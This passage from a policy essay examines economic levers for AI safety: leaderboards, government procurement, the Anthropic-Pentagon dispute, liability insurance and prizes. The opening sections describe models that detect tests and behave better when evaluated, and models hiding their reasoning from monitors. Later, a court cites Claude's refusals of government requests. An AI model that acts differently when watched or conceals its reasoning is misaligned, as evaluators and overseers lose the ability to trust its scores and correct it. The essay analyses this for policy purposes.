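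A model that detects tests can rank above a safer one. Suppose one model breaks the rules on 5 percent of tasks and never detects a test. Another breaks them on 10 percent of real tasks, but detects nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in those. The second model would break the rules on only 1 percent of a leaderboard's tests and rank above the first, although it is twice as likely to break them in real use. A lab that kept whichever training method gave the best score could unknowingly make its models better at detecting tests.

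Researchers detected o3's suspicions by reading its written reasoning, but this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, published in November, found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so this ability will probably grow as models improve.

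Because of these two findings, a rater who sees no mention of a test in a model's reasoning can be less sure that the model was unaware of being tested. Neither finding proves that models are hiding their suspicions from raters. The institute also concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

Some scores are less reliable than others when a model detects that it is being tested. A separate filter that blocks questions about nerve agents works the same way whether or not this happens, but scores for cheating or deception depend much more on how the model itself behaves. Models can also exploit the test itself, as Hamin and Edelman discuss in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

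One response is to measure models in real use, as the researchers who caught Volkswagen did with cars. A task from someone who wants the work done gives a model less evidence that it is being tested. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real tasks. Arena checks for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished work.

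Monitoring real use is a poor way to find rare dangers, though. The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model did nothing wrong in any of them, its true rate of serious misconduct could still be about 1 in 1,100. At that rate, an agent that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about 900 times each day.

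## Government purchasing rules

A safety leaderboard affects a lab's income only if it changes what somebody buys. Governments are well placed to use one when buying because they buy a lot, announce their criteria in advance and answer to people who might be harmed by a product even if they never use it.

A government can make a lab's revenue depend on its products' safety scores by setting a minimum requirement, which excludes any product below a certain score. It can also make safety a scored criterion, worth some share of each bid's marks. Or it can apply a price preference, which treats a safer bid as if it cost less.

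Suppose a state agency wants AI agents to process benefit claims, and two labs bid. The lower bid gets 100 points for price, and the other gets proportionally fewer.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Quality score | 90 | 90 |
| Safety score | 50 | 90 |

The agency gives safety a weight of w and splits the rest equally between price and quality:

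Total = w × safety + (1 − w) × (price + quality) / 2

| Weight on safety | Lab A's total | Lab B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5 | 85.5 | Lab A |
| 20% | 86.0 | 86.0 | Tie |
| 30% | 81.5 | 86.5 | Lab B |

At 10 percent, Lab A wins despite being much less safe, so the criterion doesn't change either lab's revenue. A minimum safety score of 60 would exclude Lab A at any price. A price preference would have to exceed 20 percent to change the winner, because a 20 percent reduction brings Lab B's price to exactly $10 million.

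With a 30 percent weight, Lab A could win the contract back by raising its safety score from 50 to 67 or by cutting its price to about $8.2 million. It has a reason to make its product safer only if doing so costs less than both the $1.8 million discount and gaming the score.

Government purchasing rules benefit other customers if it is cheaper for the supplier to improve everything it sells than to maintain two versions. A lab that trains a model to be more honest will probably sell that model to everyone. But it can easily switch a filter on for one customer and off for another.

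### Green buildings and Energy Star computers

The best evidence that public purchasing can change what private customers buy comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a points-based environmental standard from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The rules did not apply to private developers, so any increase in private LEED buildings would be a spillover.

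Cities that adopt green purchasing rules may already have greener residents and developers, so Simcoe and Toffel compared them over time with similar cities that had no such rule. They also used instrumental variables to try to isolate differences in adoption that were unrelated to local tastes. They found that the rules increased private use of LEED and led local building professionals to invest in green expertise.

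That second result suggests how the spillover works. Developers are reluctant to ask for LEED buildings where few architects know the standard, and architects have little reason to learn it until clients ask. When a city requires LEED for its own buildings, architects have a reason to learn the standard, and private developers can then hire them. Government demand for AI safety tests might similarly lead more people to train as evaluators, which would make testing cheaper for everyone else.

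A LEED certificate describes a building's design and doesn't prove that the building saves energy. Green buildings can also lower their owners' bills, whereas a company that buys a model with better protection against bioweapons gains almost nothing itself. Private buyers may therefore be slower to follow the government's example on safety features that mainly protect other people than they were on green buildings.

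The federal government used its buying power in a similar way with computers. The Energy Star label for energy-efficient products began in 1992, and in April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met its standard. Manufacturers that wanted federal sales had to make machines that used little power when idle, and they had little reason to design a more wasteful version for other buyers. The label became common on office equipment during the 1990s. But the order applied nationwide at once, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the change it caused.

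### The gas-powered alarm clock

Tying public money to a label also gives companies more reason to cheat to get it. By 2010, the government had set aside about $300 million for state rebates on energy-efficient products, including Energy Star ones. Yet Energy Star relied mainly on manufacturers to report their own results honestly.

Congress's auditors tested the Energy Star programme with invented products and published the results in GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010). They set up four fake manufacturers, all of which easily became Energy Star partners, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010). Of the 20 products the fake companies submitted, the programme approved 15, rejected two and did not respond about the other three.

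One of the fake products Energy Star approved was a gas-powered alarm clock. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes others that sounded plausible but came with false data, some of it showing better performance than anything on the market. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reports that real companies asked to buy two of the products because they had found the fake manufacturers on Energy Star's list of partners.

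The test showed that cheating was easy, but it didn't show that many real manufacturers were cheating. The programme changed its rules anyway, and from 2011 manufacturers had to have their products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an independent body. Some products were also checked later. Manufacturers still pay for certification, so the new system shares some weaknesses with issuer-pays ratings, but it would be much harder to get a made-up product like the alarm clock certified.

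### What governments ask of AI suppliers

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, has written an AI-specific contract clause. It issued the clause before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so the terms may still change. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

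Under the clause, a supplier must give notice when it changes a model, and the government can access the replacement and run its own tests on it. This matters for any purchasing rule based on a safety score, because one model's score is little evidence about the model that replaces it six months later. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy these terms, but accepts that they lack GSA's bargaining power. If many companies copied them, the clause could spread good practice much as the Californian building rules did.

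Federal rules also cover what models output. An executive order from July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. White House guidance that December told them to ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a lab's summary of what a model can do and how the lab tested it. When GSA consulted on its draft clause in summer 2026, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it. Their concerns included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

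The testing and neutrality terms mostly protect the government as a customer, so a model could meet both and still help someone make a chemical weapon.

Some of the most detailed contract terms come from the European Union, where a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated a set of model clauses for AI in 2025. The full version covers risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and audits for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, but buyers don't have to use it. California's guidelines, which followed a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom, ask bidders to disclose generative AI so that agencies can assess the risks before signing a contract.

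None of these rules ties a contract to a published safety score. A government that wanted to reward external safety could, for example, require a lab to pass FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It could also require an outside audit, although the lab should not choose the auditor.

### How much is a government customer worth?

Governments' total share of the labs' revenue is uncertain, but a single contract can be a small part of a lab's revenue. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The full contract amount, spread evenly over the two years, would have been about 0.7 percent of that.

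A government can have much more influence than its own spending suggests, because it also decides what its contractors may use. Anthropic said in court that it could lose several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if all the measures the government took against it early that year came back into force. The dispute behind those measures shows that a large buyer can penalise a supplier's restrictions as well as reward them.

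### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The Pentagon's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.

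The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected instead to a supplier having any veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

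Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would be weak protection. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon might prefer another supplier and offered to help it switch.

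Both restrictions are examples of external safety. They protect people the military might watch or shoot, and make the product less useful to the customer.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

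Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within about a week, agencies including the State Department and the Treasury had begun removing Claude.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

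### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and one designation |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
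| September 25 | The Washington court upholds its designation by 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's official justification was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

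The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could cause an operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law the Pentagon had used (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

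Lin's findings make a deliberate shutdown by Anthropic look very unlikely. The model itself could still refuse a task, which is a reasonable worry for an army. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a buyer worried about this can test the model before using it, or buy another one. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, but she objected to punishing Anthropic well beyond that.

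MeriTalk reported that after the first rulings, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. The later rulings did not change this. On September 29, four days after losing in Washington, the company signed the White House Accord with the same administration. By November 20, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

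### Did other customers respond?

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

Some of them may have gone further than the designation required. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That restriction was much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced, but a contractor that depends on the Pentagon has good reason to avoid a company its largest customer has denounced. Government disapproval can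 therefore spread through private markets, as a green building rule can.

Consumers, by contrast, made Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend, overtaking ChatGPT. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day after OpenAI announced its deal. Claude had not changed between Thursday and Saturday, so the dispute was the likely cause. This is some of the clearest evidence that people will choose an AI supplier for reasons other than capability or price.

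The surge in downloads is still weak evidence that people will pay for safety. The app was free, and a one-day surge doesn't show how many people kept using it. They may have been responding to the publicity, or to their feelings about Trump, rather than to the two restrictions.

Anthropic's sales have grown rapidly despite the dispute, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Lin's injunction limited the damage, and customers still wanted Claude models because they were among the most capable available. The company nevertheless told investors that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

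Other labs can see that Anthropic kept its two restrictions and survived, but lost its Pentagon business to competitors that were willing to sign. Hegseth could reject the restrictions partly because he had those competitors to turn to. If every leading lab had insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, settle for a weaker model or try to compel a company to supply a model without them.

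## Insurance pricing

Liability insurers pay when a policyholder harms other people, including people who never bought its product, so they have a financial reason to care about those people's safety. They can charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. But they pay only up to a limit, and the worst AI disasters would cost far more than any policy now covers.

### What a safer lab would save

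An insurer starts with its expected claims, meaning the chance of a loss multiplied by what it would have to pay. Economists call this the fair premium:

Fair premium = p × min(L, K)

Here p is the yearly chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss, K is the policy limit, and "min" means the smaller of L and K. If a company has a $1 billion policy and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, its fair premium is $5 million a year. The insurer then adds an amount for overhead, profit and the capital it holds in case of a bad year. If these additions make up 30 percent of the price, the company pays about $7.1 million a year.

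Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and safety work would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million a year. But if the lab's insurance pays at most $1 billion, the fair premium would fall only from $10 million to $5 million a year. If the safety work cost $50 million a year, it would prevent ten times that much expected harm, but the savings on the premium would cover only a tenth of the cost.

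Besides the premium, the lab has another reason to be careful, because a court could make it pay damages out of its own assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Such a firm is "judgment proof", and it takes too little care because it can't lose more than it has. If the lab in the example could pay at most $40 billion, its own expected loss would be $400 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $200 million. It would therefore turn down a precaution that cost $300 million a year and prevented $500 million of expected harm.

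Such a firm also has little reason to buy enough insurance. Full cover for the $100 billion disaster would cost the lab $1 billion a year at a fair price, but without insurance it expects to lose only $400 million a year. The extra $600 million would pay for compensation that victims would not otherwise receive.

A government could make the lab buy the cover anyway. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken them when insurers can't. The table applies this to the example, showing how much the lab would save each year in premium and its own expected losses combined if it halved the risk.

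| Compulsory cover | Insurer can observe the safety work | Insurer can't observe it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| $20 billion | $300 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Nothing |

A fully insured lab gains exactly as much from safety as everyone else does if its insurer can observe safety work. If the insurer can't, the lab has no financial reason to do that work, because its premium stays the same either way and the insurer pays for the whole loss. The $20 billion policy doesn't weaken the lab's incentive even if the insurer observes nothing, because the disaster would still wipe out the lab's own $40 billion.

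### Moral hazard and adverse selection

A lab with full cover and an insurer that can't observe its work is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers also face adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. Suppose one lab has a 1 percent chance of a disaster and another has a 3 percent chance, so their fair premiums for $1 billion of cover are $10 million and $30 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both $20 million. The safer lab may then not buy, leaving the insurer to cover only the riskier one for $10 million less than the fair premium.

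*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools that insurers use against moral hazard. A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of each claim. Discounts reward precautions that the insurer can check, for example through inspections. An insurer can also refuse cover, exclude particular dangers from a policy, or reject a claim from a customer who broke the policy's terms. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff) includes research among insurers' regulatory activities, and the crash tests that American car insurers fund are an example.

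Insurers can offer a discount for better security, which gives a lab a reason to improve it. Excluding cyberattacks from coverage protects the insurer even if the lab improves nothing, so it doesn't necessarily make the public safer.

### Boilers, drivers and hackers

Supporters of insurance as a form of regulation often cite steam boilers. In 1865, boilers exploded on the American steamboat Sultana and more than 1,100 people died. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. The company inspected boilers before insuring them and regularly afterwards, and an owner who ignored a corroded plate or a faulty safety valve could lose coverage.

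Insurance alone didn't stop boiler explosions. In 1905, one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote compulsory boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code about a decade after the explosion. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but laws, engineering standards and materials were all improving, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed. Boilers also suited inspection unusually well, because an engineer could often find the fault before an explosion.

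Car insurance provides better evidence. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it track their driving. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, their data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them. The programme therefore reduced both adverse selection and moral hazard. But many drivers were reluctant to join, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them. Zhu and two co-authors (2017) studied a similar programme and also found that drivers became safer after they joined.

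Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI, but its record is weaker. A 2019 study by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined the pricing rules that American cyber insurers had filed with regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and others relied mainly on a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the company's security. In 2021, RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

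Insurance may have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers, often chosen with an insurer's help, commonly discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, because lawyers for people harmed by the breach might obtain the report.

Many insurers began to require basic protections, such as a second login step, only after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020. These requirements probably helped. But insurers also paid many of the ransoms, and *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that this money helped hackers launch more frequent and sophisticated attacks. A policy can therefore protect its holder while increasing the danger to everyone else.

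### Regulation or damage control?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at collecting and using information about risk. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government officials aren't paid for performance. In one of their examples, most homebuyers can't judge how well a house would survive a storm or an earthquake, but an insurer that covers thousands of houses has the data and a reason to find out.

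Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers' discounts and inspections mostly undo some of the harm insurance causes by making people less careful. They think insurers face serious obstacles to making policyholders safer than they would be without insurance.

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Suppose a factory would have 10 accidents a year without insurance, 14 with insurance but no inspections, and 12 with both. The inspections prevent two accidents, but the factory still has two more than it would without insurance. Jin and Vasserman's study compares monitored and unmonitored drivers who all had insurance, which is like comparing 12 with 14. It shows that monitoring makes insured drivers safer, but it doesn't show whether having insurance reduces accidents overall.

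Trout accepts that insurance can have either effect. Whether the good effect is larger depends partly on how careless the company would be without insurance. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, so an insurer can do little more to prevent those harms. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic failures of external safety, where competition and overconfidence leave companies furthest from the right level of care.

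Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the research. The argument about what insurers could do is sensible, but it depends on conditions that the AI insurance market doesn't yet meet.

### Policies for companies that use AI

Most of the new AI insurance market serves companies that use AI, such as a shop whose chatbot quotes the wrong price or a bank whose agent leaks customer records. Many older policies don't mention AI, but courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. Trout reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025.

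Insurers have been trying to remove that ambiguity. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers as preparing to exclude the risk. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI and that no clear standard has emerged. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover.

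When an insurance policy excludes AI, a company that uses AI has more reason to choose a reliable model, because it has to pay for the model's mistakes. But the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect the model or reward the choice of a safer one. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more concerned that companies will be too nervous to use AI, and proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market. More insurance for these companies might speed up adoption without making a catastrophe less likely.

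Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI systems. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it should. AIUC combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers areas including security, reliability and data privacy. A company that sells agents pays for tests and an outside audit, and can use the resulting certificate to reassure customers and obtain insurance.

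AIUC and the audit firms profit if more companies adopt the standard. One of those firms is Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House Accord for having no rules on auditors. Companies that sell agents pay for their own certificates, so AIUC-1 has some of the same conflicts of interest as bond ratings. But unlike a bond rating agency, an insurer that certifies an unsafe agent may have to pay the resulting claims. AIUC would have less reason to be strict if it earned fees and commissions while other insurers paid most of the claims.

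The standard could still improve private safety, since faulty agents cause frequent small losses that insurers can learn from. It is much less relevant to whether a lab's next model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What cover the leading labs have

Labs buy insurance too, but little about their policies is public. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower. Both said the cover fell far short of what lawsuits against the company could cost. Under a $300 million limit, halving the chance of the $100 billion disaster would cut the fair premium by $1.5 million.

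Even that assumes the policy covers such a disaster. Trout considers it almost certain that labs' existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single underlying mistake. If that limit is $5 million, the insurer would pay at most $5 million for a data breach, even if it led to 50 lawsuits.

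OpenAI has considered setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. A company that insures itself avoids moral hazard because it bears its own losses. But no outside insurer inspects it, and it can't pay claims that exceed its own funds.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurers may also lack the expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without limit. According to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s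 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), its insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The $100 billion loss in the example is about 67 times larger than that settlement.

### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

Trout proposes that governments make leading labs insure against catastrophes specifically. Requiring low-limit coverage of routine accidents would add little, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already discourage such accidents. Trout would also bar a lab from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that the lab owns.

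The ideal insurer in this proposal is a single specialist that covers all the major labs, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. If several insurers competed, some might underprice the risk or ask fewer questions to win business, and a lab could shop for the most lenient one. A single insurer would prevent that and could also pay for research that benefits every lab. But labs that owned their insurer might vote for lax standards, so someone else would have to supervise it.

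Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could probably pay that much themselves, so compulsory insurance would do little to cover damages beyond their own means. Trout therefore expects the benefit to come mainly from the insurer's inspections and research. The requirement would matter more for a smaller lab that couldn't pay $20 billion from its own assets.

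Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort for disasters too large for any commercial insurer, and charge labs premiums based on their risk. Trout acknowledges that no payout would help anyone after human extinction. The premium for that risk would instead work as a tax on dangerous activity, and the government could spend the money on safety.

### Punitive damages for near misses

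The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make labs pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a lab risked causing something much worse.

In the earlier example, the lab could pay only $40 billion of a $100 billion disaster. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the unpaid $60 billion amounts to $600 million a year in expected harm that the lab can ignore. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a smaller accident. Punitive damages of $3 billion for that accident would add $600 million a year to the lab's expected costs. If safety work halved both risks, the lab would save $300 million a year in expected punitive damages as well as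 the original $200 million, for a total of $500 million, which equals the full reduction in expected harm from the disaster.

Weil's plan works only if a dangerous lab is likely to have a smaller accident before a catastrophe, and if that accident reveals something about the larger risk. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, the courts would have no earlier accident to punish. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. Weil recognises that the law would have to change for his plan to work fully.

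A lab facing a $3 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Governments would need to require labs to report near misses, and to punish concealment more heavily than accidents.

### Sharing the bill, as nuclear operators do

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory for American nuclear plants. Each site must now have about $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all American reactors share the excess, and pay up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about any remaining losses.

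Every nuclear plant operator may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives them confidential ratings. The industry's mutual property insurer has used these ratings in setting premiums, so this safety metric affects a company's costs even though the public never sees it. The government also licenses the plants and keeps its own inspectors at them, so safety doesn't depend on the insurers alone.

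The model would be harder to apply to AI because the United States has only a handful of leading labs, compared with more than 90 reactors. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord had to raise $100 billion between them, each would owe nearly $17 billion.

Capping and sharing liability would also weaken each lab's incentive to reduce its own risk. If six labs shared a maximum of $16 billion equally, each would pay about $2.7 billion after a disaster, regardless of which one caused it. A lab that halved its own 1 percent risk would then save only about $13 million a year, compared with $200 million under ordinary liability. The labs would have to inspect one another very well to make up the difference, and they might object to showing their unreleased models to rivals' inspectors.

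### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Every scheme that relies on insurers faces the objection that nobody knows what to charge. EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses because they lack reliable data on past incidents. Suppose six labs operated for ten years without a catastrophe. That record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 5 percent per lab, so the fair annual premium for $1 billion of cover could be anything from almost nothing to $50 million. The labs would also have replaced their models many times in that time.

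Insurers normally protect themselves by covering many customers whose losses are independent. But if 10,000 companies rely on the same model, one flaw could hurt them all at once. If each company lost $1 million, the losses would total $10 billion.

Insurers have covered risks with little data before. The American nuclear insurance pool began covering plants in 1957, when almost no commercial reactors had operated. It dealt with the uncertainty partly by setting aside a large share of each premium and, after ten years, refunding whatever it hadn't needed for claims. An AI insurer could do the same, so labs would lose less if it overcharged them at first.

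Refunds can correct a premium that was too high for everyone, but an insurer can't use them to work out which lab deserves a discount. To do that, it needs to know which precautions reduce the risk, and by how much. Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a pump or valve would fail and work out what would happen next, but AI insurers have no comparable method.

An insurer could start with dangers that are easier to test, such as how much effort an attacker needs to defeat a model's safeguards or steal a copy of the model. It could also require labs to report near misses as a condition of cover, then share the lessons with the other labs it insures. Cyber insurers' experience suggests writing that condition into the policy from the start, before lawyers have a reason to keep the details out of writing.

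## Prizes and bug bounties

The sponsor of a prize only has to describe the result it wants and pay whoever produces it, whereas an insurer has to estimate how likely a disaster is before it can reward a lab for being safer. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) defines a challenge prize as a reward for whoever first, or most effectively, solves a problem. In an advance market commitment, governments or donors promise to buy a product at an agreed price before companies have made it in quantity. A bug bounty pays people who report faults in an existing product.

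A prize can work if the sponsor can specify the goal, check whether someone has reached it, and offer enough money to change people's plans. In 1959, a British industrialist offered £50,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure-of-eight course. The American engineer Paul MacCready showed no interest until 1976, when he noticed that the prize roughly matched his $100,000 debt. He won it the following year. *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?* (Davis and Davis, 2004) explains that he realised he could ignore the safety margins of an ordinary hang glider, because his aircraft had to fly the course only once. The winning aircraft met the sponsor's rules but wasn't practical.

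Sponsors and winners can also disagree about whether someone has met the goal. In 1714, the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. According to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

Bounties are easier to specify. A company can recognise a fault when someone demonstrates it, even if nobody can define a perfectly safe product.

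### The $30 million refrigerator

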